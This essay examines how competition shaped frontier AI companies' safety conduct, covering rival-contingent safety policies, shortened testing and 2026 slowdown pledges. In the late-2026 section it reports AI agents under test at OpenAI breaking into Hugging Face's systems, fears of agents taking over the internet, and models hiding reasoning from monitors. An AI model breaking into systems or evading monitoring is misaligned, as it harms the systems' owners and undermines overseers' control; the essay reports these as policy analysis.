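Executives' opinions about the danger are a poor guide to what their companies will do, so it helps to look at what the companies have done. Several people who feared AI founded its leading companies, although one would expect them to have stayed out of the business if fear reduced racing.

### Founders who were afraid

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he told Musk by email that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he would rather someone other than Google did it first. That December the two men and several others announced OpenAI, at first a non-profit laboratory.

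The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Because Altman wrote it privately, it is better evidence than a press release, though he was courting Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI. He argued from the premise that advanced AI was inevitable, a belief that von Wendt thinks may be self-fulfilling.

Some of the founders' fear was about who would win. Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, wrote to Musk in 2017 that he shared Musk's concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Anyone convinced that nobody can control AGI would lose this reason to compete. Altman's blog post describes a different danger, a machine that kills people out of indifference. People with that fear can keep competing if they think they would be more careful than Google.

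Anthropic began in much the same way. Amodei, who had led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded the company in 2021. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic said it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but added that "we aren't confident it will go well". It argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that careful developers should be among the leaders. In March 2023 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, registered a new AI company, xAI. Later that month he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

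These cases show that fear can be a reason to enter the race, but not how often it is. People who stayed out of the field because of fear are missing from the cases, since they founded no companies and had no emails published by a court. The cases still seriously challenge the assumption that worried developers hold back, because these founders were among the most worried people in the industry and they added competitors to the race.

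In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In January 2026, in an essay that Axios covered in *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. OpenAI kept competing with his company, Anthropic. The charter let OpenAI decide whether a rival was close enough and shared OpenAI's values.

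### How rivals press on a company

Business customers can usually switch between AI models without much trouble, so a company's revenue depends on having one of the newest. Models are soon surpassed. Claude Opus 4.6 was two months old when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which broadly outperformed it, in April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

The leading companies are also close together. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Shortly before the OpenAI release, Altman declared a "code red" and told his staff to set other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. Google's managers had used the same phrase three years earlier, when ChatGPT first appeared. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so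 a lead of a few weeks leaves very little room for caution.

Investors add to the pressure. In 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. After raising money on that argument, a company can't easily announce that it will skip a generation of models. Investors also react quickly when a company seems to be falling behind. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement.

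Competition for staff makes a company harder to stop from within. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The board's legal duty was to humanity, not to shareholders. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

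The episode suggests that directors who try to stop a dangerous project might fail, because the staff could carry on the same work elsewhere. It was not a test of this, since the board did not give safety as its reason. Researchers have become even more expensive since then. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

The last source of pressure is the fear that someone worse will win the race, which affects even people who don't care about money. Anthropic used this argument in 2026 to justify changing its safety policy, saying that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

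### Shortened testing

The best-documented cases of haste come from journalists who spoke to employees and testers, usually without naming them. In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet the launch date, and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams.

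In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder noted in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* that the company published new safety rules shortly after these reports.

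Those rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contain another explanation for the shorter tests. OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often and with less training, and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. A good automated test may well find in a day what once took people weeks. But if some dangers appear only after two months of human probing, a week-long test will miss them unless the tools have improved a great deal. OpenAI also needed to test quickly because of its own release schedule, which it set with its rivals in mind.

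Google had a similar dispute in 2023, about three months after its code red. According to Bloomberg, a manager responsible for AI ethics overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready and could cause harm. She replied that more senior managers had decided to release it as a limited experiment.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 rules define two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to release a High system until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a Critical system, it must have safeguards even during development, and must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be.

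A section headed "Marginal risk" allows an exception. If another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a shorter announcement, describes the exception with the words "we may adjust our requirements".

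OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and so limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse, because strict controls on one model protect fewer people if a terrorist can already get help from another, unguarded model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a system that escapes its developer can still do harm even if another company's system has escaped too. A strict reading of the condition about overall risk should therefore rule out the exception in most loss-of-control cases, but OpenAI's leaders would decide how strictly to read it.

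The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also keeps two companies with the same rule from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other. A third company that had promised nothing could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was widely understood as a promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the exceptions to that promise. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without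 equivalent safeguards. The pledge therefore depended on what rivals did from the beginning, and more so from 2024.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. Such a model is roughly one that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. The first situation is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the promise lasts only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a close rival is careless, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they talk about a race.

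Anthropic is in effect treating the race as an assurance game, but under its policy it needs "strong evidence" about all of its competitors before it will hold back.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the planned safeguards were also more than any one company could put in place alone. RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft by states to be "currently not possible".

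Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

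Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had argued for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. To have the required security by then, the company might have had to pause for years. Karnofsky thinks such a pause would help only if other developers also slowed down, which he finds implausible, or if it alarmed the world into acting. Because the evidence is still so ambiguous, he expects people would mostly see a pause as a false alarm. He does not rule out that pausing alone could someday be the best way to raise the alarm.

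He also writes that he does not see the race as a coordination problem, although Anthropic's policy cites a "collective action problem". Presumably he thinks some rivals would continue even if everyone else agreed to stop. In that case, even widespread doubts among Anthropic's staff would do little to end the race.

Williams and Freund disagree with him about what a pause would have signaled. They think it would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have moved others to act. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not have kept. Zvi Mowshowitz is less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

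The old pledge had another flaw, which matters for any plan to stop the race through doubt. If a company must stop whenever it concludes that a model is dangerous, its staff have a motive not to reach that conclusion. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself gave this as one argument for the change. The new policy requires regular risk reports, and the people who write them may be franker because a bad report no longer forces a halt, but their frankness may also change nothing.

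Anthropic changed the policy because it expected a situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers overtook it. By its own account, it had not yet faced that situation. Expected pressure from rivals can be real, but companies can also easily cite it because nobody can check it.

### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic has also twice kept a finished model from the public. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the new market. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that Claude was now closer to the best public models. Withholding the model had delayed the chatbot race by some months at most.

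The second case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Romero 2026, *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*). Criminals could have used it to break into almost anything. Anthropic therefore gave access only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, who would find and repair the flaws first. About 50 organisations took part, according to the software blog Build Fast with AI, and Anthropic committed $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

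On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

Amodei later put the delay at four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. He said Anthropic had a model of this class in February but waited because its defences against use in hacking were unfinished. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), adds that the company had a lead of several months and probably lost a good part of it by waiting. That would be a substantial sacrifice in this market, but four months may overstate it, because every developer spends some time testing a finished model. OpenAI took about seven months with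 GPT-4. Only nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5.

The $100 million is also less of a sacrifice than it sounds, since Anthropic gave away its own product to the sort of large companies it would like to have as customers. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, regards the episode as publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compares it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2 as too dangerous, which involved some of the people who later founded Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full later that year. But publicity does not explain everything, because Anthropic could have announced the same alarming discoveries and started selling the model much sooner. Customers would presumably have paid well, since the price even for Glasswing members was five times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

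Six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic held back this model because of a danger that its new policy did not list. Williams and Freund had noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations. The company was more careful in this case than its written promises required, so they were a poor guide to its conduct. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that fixed lists of safety requirements can absorb most of a company's effort and still turn out to omit some of the biggest risks.

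Anthropic's staff could identify specific flaws in specific programs, and the delay gave partners time to repair them while Anthropic built its safeguards. A company with only a general doubt about whether anyone can control superintelligence would have no list of things to fix and no date when it could resume. The delay also applied only to sales. Employees had access to the model throughout, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, so the delay may not have slowed work on the model's successors.

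### Rivalry or ambition

A company without rivals would still want to sell its product, so only conduct that profit alone would not explain can show that rivals made developers go faster. The timing of releases is fairly good evidence of this kind. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, and both companies declared emergencies in response to a competitor's product. The reports of shortened tests fit this pattern, but impatient managers might shorten tests even without competition.

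The decision to build advanced AI at all is harder to blame on competitors, because the reward would tempt even a developer that had none. In the January essay, Amodei estimated that reward at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain. Anthropic also had investors to consider in the spring of 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Nobody has shown that the filing influenced the release date, and by Amodei's account the company was waiting for its safeguards.

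That spring is the closest thing in the record to a test of what drove Anthropic, because by most accounts it was ahead of its rivals. It did not release Mythos Preview at once, which suggests that ambition was not its only motive. But there is no sign that it used any of its lead to slow its research, which suggests that competition was not the only motive either. A longer lead, or a firm agreement with its competitors, would therefore probably have led to more careful testing and later releases. It is much less clear that either would have persuaded Anthropic to stop building more capable models.

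## What the companies did when doubts spread in late 2026

Between July and December 2026, researchers, chief scientists and chief executives at the leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing faster than they could make it safe. What followed was closer to a test of whether doubt slows a race than anything earlier, though a messy one, because the companies were also dealing with security failures and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Since anyone can claim to be worried, it helps to ask what the person or company gave up with each step.

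### From the first incidents to a call for slower progress

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Similar but less serious incidents came to light at other companies, including Anthropic.

By 30 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The letter asked the American government to support international work on technology and governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling,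 of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

Signing involved little risk or sacrifice. Some of the signatories' own bosses had signed, and the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later without committing anyone to slow down now. But researchers at rival companies learned from the letter, publicly and all at once, that they shared a worry, which gave them a small amount of the common knowledge von Wendt hopes for.

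Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory, went further in an essay on 6 September, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He hoped that developers would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards. OpenAI had launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, days earlier.

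Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He thought his colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger but felt trapped, because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

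Coxon made the clearest personal sacrifice of anyone in this period. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Had he waited, he would have received his first shares less than two weeks before the company's stock-market debut. He said he had never seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he objected to the race itself and to the shortcuts he expected it to cause.

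He did not say that control was hopeless, either. He thought the July attack had made agreements between American companies more likely, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* summarises later interviews in which he said that current models pose no risk of extinction but that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

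Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on course to find one. Unlike Coxon, Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, because he believes the company is trying its best.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack had also alarmed him. He feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

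Amodei wanted three things:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which meant giving up some secrecy and some control over its reputation. Its risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", which Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

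Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. So he wanted to slow down partly because he had become more optimistic about what safety research could achieve in that time, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would suggest.

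Altman agreed at once and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk's endorsement required nothing of him. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

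Altman elaborated on 14 September, writing that pacing did not mean stopping but that progress should be slower than it could be, as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported. He also admitted that the industry's safety policies had concentrated on the release of finished models, while the danger now arose during training. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), he said OpenAI now wrote an explicit safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expected to increase capabilities greatly. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, a model learns from rewards.

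### What OpenAI held back

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman later wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that this came "at a real competitive cost", but they did not say how long the pause lasted or how large that cost was. At the end of the month, just before its annual developer conference, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive so that the engineers could work on protecting its systems.

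These measures demanded more of the companies than signing a statement or writing a post. But by November, two months after the pause, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so its customers had waited only weeks for a newer model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures OpenAI published on 22 November include an even stronger internal model.

### A limit that developers could share

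Those figures accompanied a proposal. Pachocki suggested that all developers measure their progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor would score 1, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on samples of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives the values:

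| Model | Log-perplexity | New ability, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 narrows the model's choice from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear along the way. Pachocki thought that AI-assisted research might produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. He therefore wanted developers to agree on a limit that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone would be a replacement for the current method of reading the reasoning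 that a model writes out. That method may become less useful because advanced models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI published its figures, which let competitors see how it compared with them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expressed support and gave the figure for his company's model, 0.819. But no other developer had agreed to a limit by the time of the first reports, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

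Pachocki did not say where the limit should be, how to measure the milestone, or who would check, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity because OpenAI made most of its gains after pretraining. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted any of those gains. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness and wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements.

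In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups of students usually avoided disaster when they knew exactly where it began and almost never did when the threshold was vague. A common limit would give developers an exact number to aim for. But the students would lose their money if their group crossed the threshold, while a company that went slightly past the limit would suffer no immediate harm, so the limit would need inspectors and penalties.

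### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and would extend the delay if its safety work was unsatisfactory by then. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The limit on internal use went further than Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, which its employees could use throughout.

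Another measure targeted recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

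Anthropic's CEO called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also defends the strategy behind Anthropic, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The idea is that a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers makes others copy them. When a researcher chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down why, and he says they almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that the strategy works best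 for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Events that autumn partly support him. OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators almost immediately, and Microsoft followed OpenAI in publishing its perplexity. Both practices are fairly easy to copy, though, and it is much less certain that rivals will copy a delay in training. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also draws other companies into the race to superintelligence, which is not worth doing if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

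Altman and Brockman published their post the same day and proposed two principles. The first was to limit how much smarter superintelligence becomes than people, with limits that could rise over time. The second was to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The only new sacrifice the post mentions is publishing the perplexity figures. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

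### How much time the delays buy

A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of Anthropic's measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). By his estimate, the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind that figure somewhat underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the run presumably starts late but with better methods.

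He expects more from the waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Applies throughout the period when AI accelerates its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

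These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumption in the second row generous. A company would lose less time if it could use small upgrades immediately and wait only after major ones. Lifland's group favours a much stronger slowdown than Anthropic does, so it has some reason to find Anthropic's measures too small. It still welcomed the waiting periods and thought the 14-day version was useful practice.

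Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because a company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities appear. A company's sacrifice is therefore a poor measure of how much safer everyone becomes. Amodei had written in September that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland's figures suggest that Anthropic's 14-day wait, even if kept throughout, would gain about a month at most. If Anthropic waited alone and was not the leader, the world might gain nothing, because a competitor would reach the milestones first.

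### The work that carried on

The companies kept releasing models while calling for slower progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software engineer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article and not a strong source. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Although Hassabis had supported Amodei's appeal, Google's customers would have noticed no slowdown.

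Releases can continue for a while after research has slowed, because companies finish models before they sell them. Better evidence of the pace of research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which Anthropic allowed to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Since most of that year came before the delay, the estimate shows how much acceleration a slowdown would have to overcome, but not that the delay failed.

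### Obstacles to holding back together

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which bars rivals from agreeing to restrain trade, and they want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

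The lawsuit relies on what the executives said in public. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver from the law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI had also asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would be legal, according to a Wired report cited by Infobae. The plaintiffs treat such questions as proof that the companies understood the risk.

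The suit exposes a difficulty with relying on common knowledge. Rivals who want to hold back together need to say openly that they are willing, and the plaintiffs call those statements an offer and an acceptance. A court may well disagree, but the threat of triple damages gives company lawyers a reason to discourage frank conversations. Companies can still slow down independently, which may be partly why Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral". A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on one.

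In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. But Amodei credits the White House with two smaller steps, an accord that recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators and a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. Lotz wrote on 30 November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

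China's reaction was hostile. Romero reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had made this reading easy because he wanted an agreement with China but also wanted to deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

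Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slowed down for one or two years, it would probably use up that lead unless the export controls lengthened it, so he needs China's cooperation. Lifland thinks that many years are needed and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and worries less about using some of it.

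Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety research. Evaluators who work inside the companies could solve much of this problem, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman likewise complained that they increasingly make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This kind of secrecy can undermine pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

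### Other motives

The companies may have had reasons other than fear of losing control. OpenAI had to repair its defences after its agents broke into another company. Anthropic said its delay did not follow any incident, and the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could copy Anthropic's product, so even a company that saw no danger in superintelligence would want to guard them.

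The 14-day wait does nothing to prevent theft, so that explanation does not fit it. During the wait, Anthropic can use the new model for safety research but not to speed up work on the next one, a restriction that makes sense only if the company is worried about what AI might do. The wait is therefore better evidence of doubt about control than the longer, better-known delay. But it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and Reuters saw the gap as a sign of investor pressure.

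Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, and Tech Trenches suspects that the warnings were part of the sales pitch. The company had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October as a risk to its competitiveness. After the flotation, it presented the delay as a sign of its leadership on safety. But the disclosure is some evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus.

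Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day the essay came out. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. Even so, investors did not punish the company for the delay. If they think a six-week delay does the company little harm, the delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes, and investors might tolerate somewhat more restraint than executives assume.

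Other critics think the leading companies want regulation that protects them from competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video company that uses AI, complained that Amodei's plan would let established firms write the rules and shut out everyone else. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, similarly claims in its subtitle that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

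Some details of Amodei's plan do not fit this accusation. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal government and would keep companies liable for the harm they cause. The waiting period would also most affect companies at the frontier, including his own. But limiting every company's pace tends to keep the leaders ahead, because companies that are behind can't speed up to catch them. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

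A sincere leader and a self-interested one would therefore propose much the same law, so it is impossible to tell from the proposal which Amodei is. Coxon, who had given up his shares, wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that he had heard executives and senior researchers express the same fear in private. He is only one witness, but he had no financial reason to make Anthropic look important.

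### Impossible, or not ready yet

Nearly everyone who spoke out in these months said that control was not ready yet. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan "yet". Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. They had become more worried about how little time was left, and their proposals fit this worry, since almost all were delays, tests or conditions for continuing.

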